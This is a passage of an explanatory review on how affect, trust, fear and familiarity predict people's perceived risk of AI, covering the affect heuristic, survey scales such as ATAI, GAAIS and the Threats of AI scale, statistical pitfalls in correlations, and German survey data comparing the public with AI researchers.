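# Affect, trust and emotion as predictors of perceived AI risk

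## What research on other hazards predicts about fear of AI

Perceived risk is a person's own judgment, reported in a survey, of how dangerous something is. It can differ from the actual danger. Car crashes kill and injure far more people every year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe, as Fox-Glassman and Weber point out in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). Psychologists have measured perceived risk since the 1970s, for hazards from pesticides to handguns. One aim, as the psychologist Paul Slovic wrote in *Perception of risk* (1987), was to help policymakers anticipate how the public would respond. Since the 2010s, researchers have asked people similar questions about artificial intelligence (AI). How well can researchers predict whether someone will say AI is dangerous from how that person feels about AI and whom they trust?

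Affect is the positive or negative feeling a person has toward something, from faint liking or dislike to strong emotion. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) describes its milder form as a "faint whisper of emotion" and notes how quickly people feel it in response to a word such as *treasure* or *hate*. Integral affect comes from the thing a person is judging, such as unease about AI itself. Incidental affect has an unrelated cause, such as a bad mood, but may still influence the judgment. Trust is a willingness to rely on a developer, a government or an AI system, and a person can trust one of these without trusting the others. An AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a comparably large and lasting disaster, caused by AI. Someone who calls AI dangerous may have much milder harms in mind, such as lost jobs or privacy.

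### The affect heuristic

People often rate technologies they see as more beneficial as less risky, but a technology's usefulness doesn't determine its danger. How much fun people have on roller blades, for example, is no guide to how often they collide with cars. Across technologies, benefit and risk may even rise together, since societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. The affect heuristic is the hypothesis that people judge both risk and benefit from their overall feeling toward a technology, instead of weighing each separately. People who like nuclear power will therefore tend to judge it useful and safe, and those who dislike it will tend to judge the opposite.

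Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this by trying to change the feeling. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each technology, and then rated everything again. The students were split into four groups, which read that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high or that the benefits were low. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. The low-risk text on nuclear power described federal regulators on site and an accident rate comparable with that of other ways of producing electricity. Among students who read it, average judged risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Average judged benefit also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned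 benefits.

The effect is a fairly loose tendency, and many people did not follow the average pattern. The text shifted its target rating in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials, where a trial is one student reading about one technology. Within that half, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

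Other researchers have also reproduced this tendency, with one exception. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, reran the experiment with the same texts and 1,552 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. Reading that risks were high lowered judged benefit by about one point on the ten-point scale, and reading that they were low raised it by 0.74. Reading that benefits were high lowered judged risk by 0.62. But reading that benefits were low did not raise judged risk; if anything, judged risk fell by 0.14. The original data show the same weakness for two of the three technologies. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about danger may stir more feeling than information about usefulness, or that people may sense that useless things are seldom very dangerous.

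The experiments establish that information about one attribute can change judgments of the other. It is plausible that feeling connects the two judgments, but this is an inference that neither experiment confirms. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that a less emotional process could produce the same result, for instance if people take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. They did ask their American participants about their current mood, a measure of incidental affect, and found the link between the two ratings somewhat stronger among people in a pleasant mood.

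### Dread and unknown risk

Other researchers have studied why some hazards seem worse than others. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues had members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new and whether it kills many people at once. The nine scales largely reduced to two dimensions. Dread risk is high for hazards that seem frightening, uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic. Unknown risk is high for hazards that seem new and poorly understood, with delayed effects. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 American adults in 2013 and found similar dimensions, which together accounted for 60% of the variation in average judged risk across the 30 hazards. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*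 (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) found the two dimensions again in the average ratings of 382 people, using a list that included newer worries such as global warming and fake news, but individual people's ratings gave the scheme only modest support. AI, which was not on the 1978 list, could plausibly score high on both dimensions, because it is new and hard to understand, and the catastrophes that people imagine from it involve a loss of control.

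### How to read the numbers

Studies of attitudes to AI mostly report correlations and regression coefficients. For example, suppose 1,000 people rate their trust in AI companies and the danger of AI, each from 1 to 7. The correlation, *r*, measures how closely the two sets of ratings move together. It ranges from −1 (the ratings fall on a straight line, with danger dropping as trust rises) through 0 (no straight-line tendency) to +1 (a straight line with both rising). If *r* = −0.30, people with more trust tend to see less danger, with plenty of exceptions.

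A regression coefficient gives the difference in perceived danger that goes with one extra point of trust. If people rate the danger 0.25 points lower for each extra point of trust, the coefficient is −0.25. That figure depends on the scales, so researchers often standardise it by multiplying it by the standard deviation of trust (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average) and dividing by the standard deviation of danger. With standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.25, the result is −0.25 × 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = −0.30. A person one standard deviation more trusting than another therefore tends to rate the danger 0.30 standard deviations lower. The standardised coefficient equals the correlation when trust is the only predictor, but usually not when there are others. If trusting people also tend to like AI, adding liking to the regression might shrink the coefficient for trust to −0.10,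 which is the difference that goes with trust among people who like AI equally.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained. Here 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so differences in trust explain 9% of the variation in danger ratings. "Explain" is a statistical term here and does not mean that trust caused the variation.

Measured correlations are often about this size or smaller. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people about 33 risks, which did not include AI. People's average trust in the authorities regulating those risks correlated at −0.22 with their average perceived risk, which is about 5% shared variance. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a survey of illegal file-sharing, found a correlation of −0.20 between judged risk and judged benefit for e-books, or 4% shared variance.

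Much larger correlations usually come from averaged data, because averaging cancels out differences between individuals. Finucane and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.75 between the two kinds of shift in their experiment, and Efendic and colleagues reported −0.87 in the United States and −0.84 in the United Kingdom. Each of these correlations is based on just 12 points, one for each combination of text and technology, and each point pools responses from dozens of people or more. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) had Swedish adults rate 64 activities. The correlation between the average risk and average benefit ratings was −0.85, but correlations calculated separately for each person averaged −0.50.

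A survey about AI typically compares people's ratings of a single hazard. The link between perceived risk and benefit can be weaker still in that kind of comparison, so −0.8 is the wrong figure to expect. In a separate experiment, Finucane and colleagues had students rate 23 hazards at their own pace. The correlation across students, calculated separately for each hazard, averaged only −0.12, and for nuclear power plants it was −0.07. When other students had about five seconds per rating, the average strengthened to −0.37, which fits the idea of a mental shortcut. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so the figures for single hazards are imprecise.

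### Five predictions for AI

People who judge AI more beneficial should judge it less risky. A correlation near zero between perceived benefit and perceived risk would count against this prediction, and a positive one would count against it more heavily. A positive correlation is plausible because a person may think AI is powerful and therefore both very useful and very dangerous. The inverse relation is not universal for other hazards either. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relation between average risk and average benefit across their 30 hazards. They add that the 1978 study also found none, although Finucane and colleagues and Slovic and colleagues cite it as early evidence for an inverse relation.

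Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, surveyed 3,228 Swedes about five technologies, including vaccines and pesticides. Judged harm and benefit to humans were inversely related among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking (−0.51 for gene technology in plant breeding), but positively related among people who said they do not (+0.36). Sleboda and Lagerkvist had expected the opposite if the inverse relation came from a quick, unreflective shortcut. The positive relation may have arisen because many people in the second group gave similar ratings to every question, since the group's average ratings for both harm and benefit all lay between 6.4 and 7.5 on an 11-point scale.

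People who trust those who build or regulate AI should judge it less risky, because few people can check the safety of a technology for themselves and so they rely on those groups. Finding no link, or finding that trusting people see more danger, would count against this prediction. But the link depends on whom people trust and what they hear from them. If a developer warns that its own technology is dangerous, people who trust the developer have a reason to worry more. There is also some doubt about the common account of why trust matters. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich argued in 2000 that people rely on trust when they feel they know little about a hazard. Pauer and colleagues tried to replicate that result and found the opposite, with trust slightly more predictive among people who felt well informed. In an exploratory analysis, trust was also slightly more predictive among people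 who felt they had little personal control over the hazard.

People who fear or dread AI should judge it riskier than others do. Slovic and colleagues call dread the major determinant of public risk perception across a wide range of hazards. For AI, the prediction would fail if frightened people rated the danger no higher than calm people do. But fearing AI more or less means regarding it as dangerous, so we would learn little from a strong correlation, though a weak one would be surprising. A more demanding test compares fear with other unpleasant emotions. According to the appraisal-tendency framework, which Lu, Efendic and Feldman describe in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, each emotion disposes people to see the future in its own way. If anger at AI predicted judged danger as well as fear does, negative feeling would be enough to explain both results.

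If people find strange things more threatening than things they know, familiarity should go with lower judged risk. The prediction fails if people who use AI, or know more about it, judge it at least as dangerous as others do. This is the least certain of the five predictions, because results for other hazards already conflict. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that, with other ratings held constant, newer hazards seemed riskier, but so did hazards whose victims know precisely what they are exposed to. Smoking and handguns are old and well understood, and people rate them among the most dangerous items on the list. The separate estimates deserve some caution, because the study had nine predictors and only 30 hazards. Pauer and colleagues also found that people who felt they knew more about the risks on their list rated them as higher, with a correlation of +0.20. Having used a thing and knowing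 what can go wrong with it are both kinds of familiarity, and they may have opposite effects on judged risk.

Beliefs about AI catastrophe should follow the same pattern as milder worries. Dread risk includes the potential for catastrophe, and Slovic and colleagues argue that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people respond to its mere possibility and give too little weight to its probability. If so, feelings should predict beliefs about extinction at least as well as they predict worry about jobs or privacy. The prediction would fail if liking, trust, fear and familiarity were related to the everyday worries but unrelated to beliefs about catastrophe, or related to them in the opposite direction. That could happen if belief in catastrophe depends mainly on having heard and accepted a particular argument about future AI systems, since a person can accept such an argument while liking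 today's systems and using them every day.

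## How surveys measure feelings, trust and judged danger

To test these predictions, researchers need separate measures of how people feel about AI, whom they trust and how dangerous they think it is. They usually collect all three in one questionnaire, where people rate how much they agree with short statements. They then average several answers into a score and give it a name such as "fear" or "acceptance". These names can mislead because one score often combines answers about feelings with answers about danger.

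### The ATAI scale

The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence (ATAI) scale consists of five statements: "I fear artificial intelligence", "I trust artificial intelligence", "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind", "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind" and "Artificial intelligence will cause many job losses". In the original version, people rate each statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). The scale's developers took the themes from a debate in the German media and tested the statements on 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the UK, most of them university students.

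In all three samples the answers fell into two groups. People who trusted AI also tended to expect benefits from it, and the developers named the average of those two answers Acceptance. The answers about fear, destruction and job losses formed the other group, and the developers named their average Fear. They checked the grouping with factor analysis, a method for explaining the correlations among many answers by a few underlying quantities, called factors. An answer's loading is its correlation with its factor. In Germany the loadings on the Fear factor were 0.83 for fearing AI, 0.64 for expecting it to destroy humankind and 0.42 for expecting job losses.

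Multiplying two loadings gives the correlation that the factor implies between the two answers. For fearing AI and expecting it to destroy humankind, that is 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53, or about 28% shared variance, so the two statements are related but far from interchangeable. The implied correlation between fearing AI and expecting job losses is lower, at 0.35 in Germany and 0.19 in China, where the two-factor model described the answers poorly. The developers suggest that the students did not see job losses as much of a reason to fear AI.

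The Acceptance score has a similar problem with trust. If people with high Acceptance scores see less danger in AI, the reason could be their trust or the benefits they expect. The trust statement mentions only AI itself, so it can't show whether people trust the companies that build it or the governments that regulate it. Montag and Ali (2025), in *Can We Assess Attitudes Toward AI with Single Items?*, found that Acceptance was the best predictor of trust in ChatGPT in one of their two German-speaking samples. This is unsurprising because half of the Acceptance score is agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence". The scale's developers had asked people whether they trusted products such as Siri and Alexa, but they compared the ATAI scores only with people's willingness to use those products, because the repeated word "trust" could have inflated the correlations.

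### When the predictor contains the outcome

A third of the ATAI Fear score measures agreement that AI will destroy humankind. If a survey finds that people with high Fear scores are more likely to expect an AI catastrophe, part of that correlation is built into the score. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that frightened people are more likely to expect catastrophe.

An extreme case shows how large that part can be. Suppose the three answers in the Fear score were uncorrelated and varied equally. Their average would still correlate with each of them at 1/√3, or 0.58, because it contains them. Suppose also that researchers measured belief in catastrophe with a separate question, and that answers to it correlated at 0.70 with the "destroy humankind" statement and at zero with the other two. The Fear score would then correlate with belief in catastrophe at 0.58 × 0.70 = 0.40, even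 though fearing AI had no connection with that belief. This correlation is stronger than the link Pauer and colleagues found between trust and perceived risk for other hazards.

Researchers can avoid the problem by dropping the shared statement or analysing each statement separately, but a score based on one or two statements would usually be even less reliable than the three-item Fear score. Cronbach's alpha, which usually lies between 0 and 1, shows how consistently the answers in a score go together. For the Fear score, it was 0.66 in the original German sample, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.39 between the answers. *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, a later study that used the scale, reported 0.77.

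### The General Attitudes towards AI Scale

A longer questionnaire can still mix feeling and judgment. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) is among the most widely cited measures in the field, according to *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. In *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway tested 32 statements on 99 British workers in May 2019 and kept 20. Respondents rate each statement on a five-point scale. Twelve are positive, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", and eight are negative.

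One of the negative statements, "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous", measures perceived risk very directly. It had the highest loading of the eight, at 0.75. The same subscale includes "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" and "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence". *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Schepman and Rodway, 2022) tested the 20 statements on 304 new participants. This time the two emotional statements had the highest loadings, 0.85 for "sinister" and 0.81 for "shiver", followed by "dangerous" at 0.71. The loadings for "shiver" and "dangerous" imply a correlation of about 0.57 between shivering at the thought of AI and judging it dangerous. Using the negative subscale to predict perceived risk is therefore partly circular, because the subscale already includes a measure of perceived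 risk.

The subscale also measures trust, as Schepman and Rodway intended. They explain that "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors" measures confidence that the technology works, while statements about spying and unethical organisations measure trust in the companies behind it. They link another aspect of trust, whether people can control AI, to the statements that AI might take control of people, is sinister and is dangerous. Agreement that AI is dangerous therefore counts as an attitude, an emotional reaction and a lack of trust. Correlating this subscale with a separate measure of trust has the same problem as correlating it with perceived risk.

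Even so, people do not treat the negative statements as synonyms. Of the 99 workers in the first study, 38 agreed that AI is dangerous but only 21 found it sinister. Many people evidently think AI is dangerous without finding it sinister, which only an analysis of the separate statements would show.

Schepman and Rodway also advise against combining the scores for the positive and negative statements into one total. People who answered one set favourably tended to answer the other favourably too, but the correlation between the two factors was 0.59 in the first study and 0.40 in the second, so a person can easily find AI both exciting and dangerous. Schepman and Rodway have since cut the scale to ten statements in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2026).

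Other researchers have criticised the older scales. Krägeloh (2025) objects that the statement "I shiver with discomfort" may express anxiety more than an attitude. Stein (2024) found none of the existing measures entirely satisfactory and offered the ATTARI-12 as an alternative. Some scales separate unease from judgment. *Born to Fear the Machine?* used one with a subscale for personal unease (e.g. "Robots scare me") and another for worries about society (e.g. "Robots may make us even lazier"). According to *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, however, the AI Anxiety Scale includes a subscale on job replacement, so its measure of anxiety partly overlaps with surveys of AI's likely harms. The term p(doom) normally means a person's stated probability of AI catastrophe, but Guingrich and Graziano use it for agreement with statements of worry.

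### The Threats of AI scale

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) asks only about threats and specifies what the AI does. It surveyed 891 members of a German online panel in autumn 2019, randomly assigning each person to one of three domains: loans, job recruitment or medical treatment. People rated how threatening they found AI that performs each of four functions in that domain: recognising something (such as a disease), predicting how it will develop, recommending an action and making the decision itself. Each function had three near-identical statements, such as "recommend", "propose" and "suggest" a medical treatment, rated from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening). The table gives the average of the three answers.

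| What the AI does | Loans | Job recruitment | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Predicts | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Recommends | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Decides | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

People found AI that detects diseases barely threatening, but they were wary of AI that chooses the treatment. In every domain, they found decision-making the most threatening function by a wide margin. A single question about whether AI is dangerous doesn't capture these differences, and two people may answer it differently because one is thinking of medical scans and the other of job applications. The panel was unusually well educated (82% had the highest German school-leaving certificate), so the averages may not hold for Germans in general. The scale covers only specific uses of AI, and none of its statements is about extinction or a comparable disaster.

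Kieslich and colleagues measured fear separately by asking how strongly people felt "afraid", "frightened" and "anxious" about the use of AI in their domain. This avoids the overlap in the ATAI Fear score, because none of the three words refers to a belief about what AI will do. They criticise an earlier measure by Liang and Lee, which asked Americans how afraid they were of four things, including "Artificial intelligence" and "Robots replacing people in the work-force". Those questions mix robots with AI, and AI in general with one of its effects.

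Threat ratings predicted fear, but modestly. An extra point of threat for any one function went with about 0.19 points more fear on the five-point scale, with the other three functions held constant. Someone who rated all four functions a point higher would therefore report roughly three-quarters of a point more fear. Kieslich and colleagues take this to mean that people first judge a threat and then become afraid if they doubt they can cope with it. Under the affect heuristic, the feeling comes first. The survey measured everything only once, so the result fits either order.

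### One general level of concern?

Large differences in average concern between domains don't rule out a general concern about AI, because averages don't show whether the same people worry about every threat. Travis M. examined that question in *Study Report*, using data that Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, collected in October 2025. The 403 American participants rated 16 possible concerns about AI in random order, from "Not at all concerned" (0) to "Extremely concerned" (4). The concerns included low-quality AI content, job losses, weaponised drones and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in essentially every domain. Half the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples.

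Every concern correlated positively with every other, at 0.48 on average. A factor analysis also found one dominant factor, which accounted for about half of the variance in the ratings. This general concern factor is a tendency to be more or less worried about every AI harm at once. The correlations and the factor analysis are nearly the same evidence for it, though Travis M. presents them as separate.

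Standardising the 16 ratings gives each a variance of 1, for a total of 16. The first eigenvalue is the most variance that a single underlying dimension can capture. If every pair of concerns has the same correlation of 0.48, this eigenvalue is 1 for a rating's own variance plus 0.48 for each of the other 15 ratings. That makes 1 + 15 × 0.48 = 8.2, or 51% of the total. The remaining 15 dimensions each have an eigenvalue of 0.52, or about 3% of the variance. Real correlations are not all equal, but if they average 0.48, the first dimension still accounts for at least 51%, so the dominant factor follows almost automatically from the average correlation.

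One factor can stand out even when the correlations are weak. If the average correlation among the 16 variables were only 0.20, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 15 × 0.20 = 4, while each of the others would be about 0.8. The first factor would still look much larger than the rest on a chart, even though it explained only a quarter of the variance.

It is harder to say what the factor is. It could be a general feeling, since people who dislike AI may rate everything about it as more worrying, as the affect heuristic implies. It could also be a general belief. Someone who thinks AI will become very powerful and that nobody will control it well has a reason to worry about scams, surveillance, job losses and superintelligence alike, whatever they feel about AI. Or it could be a habit of answering, since some people simply choose higher numbers than others.

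The differences between the concerns do not rule out any of these. Participants were much less concerned about AI systems suffering than about anything else on the list, so they were evidently reading the questions. But a person who habitually adds a point to every answer will still rate AI suffering below misinformation. Political differences are slightly better evidence that content matters. More conservative participants were less concerned about inequality (*r* = −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (*r* = −0.16), but not about the other 14 items. A habit that shifted every answer equally would not produce that pattern. Still, these correlations are small, and they reflect what is distinctive about two items more than what all 16 share.

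Two extra questions in the same format would help separate the three readings. The first could ask about the benefits of AI. People who dislike AI should rate its benefits lower, while people who habitually choose high numbers should rate them higher. People who think AI will be powerful might also rate its benefits higher, so the second question should ask about an unrelated hazard, such as influenza. A habit of choosing high numbers would also raise the rating for influenza, but a belief about AI would not.

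The word "concerned" is ambiguous because it combines how likely people think a harm is with how much they would mind it. For example, Travis M. suggests that people may worry little about AI suffering because they think it improbable or because they don't think it would matter. Answers also depend on whether the question is about society or people's own lives. When asked about AI in general, 55% of participants in the survey were highly concerned about its effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives.

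### Correlations that come from the questionnaire

Most surveys about AI ask the same people similar questions in the same format at the same time. The correlation this produces is called common-method variance, and respondents' answering habits are one source of it. It can strengthen some correlations and weaken others.

A habit of agreeing with statements can make fear look like a far better predictor of perceived risk than trust, even when the two are equally good. Suppose that 80% of the variance in each answer comes from what a person thinks and 20% from this habit. Answers to two statements with unrelated content would then correlate at 0.20. If the true correlation between "I fear AI" and "AI is dangerous" were 0.50, the observed correlation would be 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.60. For "I trust AI" and "AI is dangerous", with a true correlation of −0.50, it would be 0.80 × (−0.50) + 0.20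 = −0.20. Other habits can have the opposite effect. For example, people who want to seem consistent may exaggerate the contrast between their trust and their sense of danger.

Some evidence suggests that wording affects surveys about AI in this way. Krägeloh gave 96 statements about AI, 54 of them negative, to 604 American adults in January 2024. When the analysis allowed for two dimensions, the statements divided largely by whether their wording was positive or negative, whatever their subject. Another analysis reversed the scores of the negative statements and then removed the statements that fitted worst. The 14 that remained were all positive. Krägeloh takes this pattern to suggest a method effect.

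Krägeloh nevertheless concludes that positive and negative attitudes are distinct, and built a new scale with eight statements for each. The statements may instead have grouped by wording. These data can't easily separate the two explanations, because the positively worded statements are also the ones that express approval. A better test would include statements such as "AI is harmless", which is positively worded but concerns danger. If answers to it grouped with answers to "AI is exciting" instead of "AI is dangerous", wording would be the more likely explanation. The same doubt applies to the ATAI and the GAAIS, because both divide into a positive and a negative subscale.

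### Sjöberg's objection

Researchers who say that affect shapes perceived risk often measure affect by valence, a rating of how negative or positive something is overall. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that these ratings capture attitudes rather than emotions, and that there is only weak evidence that affect or emotion, in the usual sense of those words, governs perceived risk. He found that a major factor is how severe people think the consequences would be. Thinking about severe consequences may stir up emotion, but a person can also judge them severe while feeling calm.

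The objection matters because a link between attitude and perceived risk is much less interesting than a link between emotion and perceived risk. Believing that something is dangerous is a good reason to have a negative attitude toward it, so a correlation between the two might show only that people's opinions are consistent.

The reply to Sjöberg is that affect includes faint feelings as well as strong emotions, so showing that valence ratings fail to capture terror or rage is not a refutation. In *The affect heuristic* (2007), Slovic, Finucane and colleagues add that a person need not be conscious of the feeling. Some evidence also does not depend on asking people how they feel. In 2010, Simone Dohle and colleagues linked affect to risk perception with a version of the implicit association test, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words or pictures into categories.

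This answers the complaint about terminology but does not show that any particular rating reflects a feeling. Someone could choose "very negative" after reading a persuasive article about AI and feel little at the time. A definition that allows for unconscious feelings makes that possibility hard to rule out.

Data from Montag and Ali suggest that Sjöberg's concern applies to AI scales even when their names refer to an emotion. Participants in their second sample rated the statement "I have a negative attitude toward AI", which mentions neither fear nor danger. These ratings correlated with ATAI Fear scores at 0.63 among the 157 people who knew of ChatGPT and 0.72 among the 229 who did not. Fear scores correlated even more strongly with the negative half of the GAAIS, at 0.73 and 0.79. Scales this short are too unreliable to correlate much more strongly, even if they measure the same thing.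 A high ATAI Fear score is therefore better evidence of a negative attitude toward AI than of fright. The "afraid", "frightened" and "anxious" ratings that Kieslich and colleagues used come closer to measuring an emotion.

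## General feeling toward AI and the balance of risk and benefit

The first prediction is that people who judge AI more beneficial will also judge it less risky. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*. They asked 1,100 adults in Germany, a sample that resembled the population in age, gender and education, about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years.

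Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements on six-point scales for the development's likelihood, its risk to them personally, its usefulness and its valence (from negative to positive). Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral. They also asked about harm to society but dropped that question because the answers correlated so strongly with those about personal risk (*r* = 0.93). The table shows average ratings for eight of the statements.

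| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | +20 | +5 | +31 | +24 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +47 | +21 | +32 | +16 |
| independently drives automobiles | +69 | +36 | +22 | +4 |
| decides on medical treatments | +30 | +46 | +6 | −15 |
| creates valuable works of art | +15 | −11 | −38 | −16 |
| controls our search for partners | +24 | +21 | −14 | −16 |
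| makes political decisions | −17 | +63 | −31 | −50 |
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +68 | −27 | −66 |

Across all 71 statements, German respondents' ratings averaged +35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for valence. Only 16 statements had a positive average valence. These figures depend heavily on which statements were included. Several describe developments that almost anyone would call bad, such as criminals misusing AI, and a list with more statements about tools like spell-checkers would have made respondents look more favorable toward AI.

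About 230 people rated each of the 71 statements. Across the statements' average ratings, risk correlated at −0.52 with benefit and −0.80 with valence, while benefit correlated at +0.90 with valence. People therefore tended to rate the riskier developments as less useful, as the affect heuristic predicts, but average risk and benefit ratings shared only about 27% of their variance.

Expected likelihood did not correlate significantly with any other rating, although its correlation with benefit (+0.28) came close to significance. Its correlation with risk was +0.15, which is lower than one would expect if risk means the chance of harm multiplied by its severity. People thought AI was unlikely to make political decisions within ten years, yet they rated that almost as risky as criminal misuse, which they fully expected. They may have neglected probability, as Slovic and colleagues say people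 do when an outcome provokes strong emotion. But they may also have taken the question to mean how bad the outcome would be if it happened, which is a reasonable reading.

Brauner and colleagues predicted valence from risk and benefit together. In the published version, the coefficients are −0.490 for risk and +0.672 for benefit, so a statement that people rated 10 points riskier but equally useful had a valence about 5 points lower. The two ratings explained 96.5% of the variance in average valence. Brauner and colleagues conclude that benefits shape people's overall view of AI more than risks do, and that demonstrating benefits is the key to more positive attitudes. But the regression results would be much the same if people's feelings came first and shaped their judgments of both risk and benefit.

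### Statements and people

All of these correlations are across statements, and they show that the developments people consider risky are mostly ones they consider useless. They can't test the first prediction, which is about differences between people. A correlation across people can even have the opposite sign, as in this invented example, where three people rate the risk and then the benefit of three uses of AI from 1 to 10.

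| Risk / benefit | Ana | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1 / 5 | 3 / 7 | 5 / 9 | 3 / 7 |
| Recruitment | 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 7 / 7 | 5 / 5 |
| Surveillance | 5 / 1 | 7 / 3 | 9 / 5 | 7 / 3 |
| Average | 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 7 / 7 | 5 / 5 |

The right-hand column compares the three uses. As average risk rises from 3 to 7, average benefit falls from 7 to 3, so the correlation is −1. The bottom row compares the three people, and there the correlation is +1. Cara sees more risk and more benefit than Ana, perhaps because she thinks AI is more powerful. A researcher who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that people who find AI useful think it is safe, but in this group the people who see more benefit also see more risk.

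Brauner and colleagues also averaged each person's 15 ratings to compare risk and benefit across people. The correlation was −0.64, or 41% shared variance. Respondents who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, unlike Ana, Ben and Cara, so the first prediction holds in this sample. By comparison, age, gender, readiness to use technology and self-reported understanding of AI together explained only 6% of the variance in perceived risk.

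Cara's pattern also appeared, but weakly. People who thought the developments were more likely saw slightly more risk (+0.21) and slightly more benefit (+0.14) in them.

A survey with one question about risk and one about benefit would still find a weaker correlation than −0.64. That figure is based on averages of 15 ratings, which remove much of the noise in a person's answers. Chance also strengthens the correlation a little, because someone who happened to draw the statements about warfare and crime would have a higher risk score and a lower benefit score than someone who drew those about health and innovation.

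The layout of the scales can also affect how strong the inverse relation looks. If respondents tended to tick the right-hand side, the relation would look stronger with "high-risk" and "useless" both on the right, and weaker with "high-risk" and "useful" there. The study's 2024 preprint lists "high-risk" and "useless" at the same end of the scales, while a later paper on the same survey lists "high-risk" and "useful" at the same end.

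### Does one feeling explain both ratings?

These data allow a more exact test of the affect heuristic. If valence accurately measures a person's feeling, and that feeling is the only link between risk and benefit, then the correlation between risk and benefit should equal the product of their correlations with valence.

Across people, valence (how positively they feel about AI) almost fully accounts for the negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Valence correlated at −0.75 with risk and +0.87 with benefit. If it fully accounted for the relationship, risk and benefit would correlate at −0.75 × 0.87 = −0.65, and the observed correlation was −0.64. (A table in the preprint gives −0.71 instead of −0.75, which would make the product −0.62.) Perceived risk and benefit are therefore nearly unrelated among people who feel equally positive about AI.

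This is what the affect heuristic implies, but Sjöberg's objection to valence ratings applies fully here because the survey asked only whether each development was positive or negative. An unemotional general opinion of AI, or a habit of giving favourable answers, would produce the same results.

Across statements, if one overall feeling about each development explained both ratings, risk and benefit would correlate at −0.80 × 0.90 = −0.72, but the observed correlation was only −0.52. Among statements with the same valence, those rated riskier tended to be rated more useful, with a correlation of nearly +0.8. For example, the table above shows that people disliked AI that creates art, AI that controls the search for partners and AI that decides on medical treatments about equally. They considered the art safe but useless and the treatment decisions risky but slightly useful, with partner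 search in between. It seems that people can weigh danger against benefit when they compare uses of AI, even though their general attitude affects both ratings.

A survey in Britain and the Arab Gulf states also suggests that people weigh risk against benefit to some extent. Rahman, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, gave 639 people four scenarios that varied in how much the AI does on its own and how much harm a failure would cause. People who saw more risk had more ethical concerns, and people who expected more positive change had fewer. When a failure would be serious, the link between perceived risk and ethical concern also depended on how much positive change people expected. If perceived risk and expected benefit reflected the same feeling, one would do little to change the effect of the other.

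### AI researchers

If the inverse relation comes from a shortcut that people use when they know little about a technology, it should be weaker among experts. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave the same 71 statements to 119 academic AI researchers and compared their answers with those of the 1,100 Germans. The study appeared in *AI & Society* in 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts by emailing about 450 people and asking them to forward the invitation, so the sample was not random, and 77 of the 119 participants were from Germany.

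On average, the researchers saw less risk than the public (+19 against +35) and more benefit (+15 against −5). One of the widest gaps was over AI that decides on medical treatments. The researchers rated its risk at +13 and its benefit at +55, while the public rated them at +46 and +6. But the researchers saw more risk than the public in AI that writes the news (+70 against +50) and in AI that favours certain groups of people (+62 against +38).

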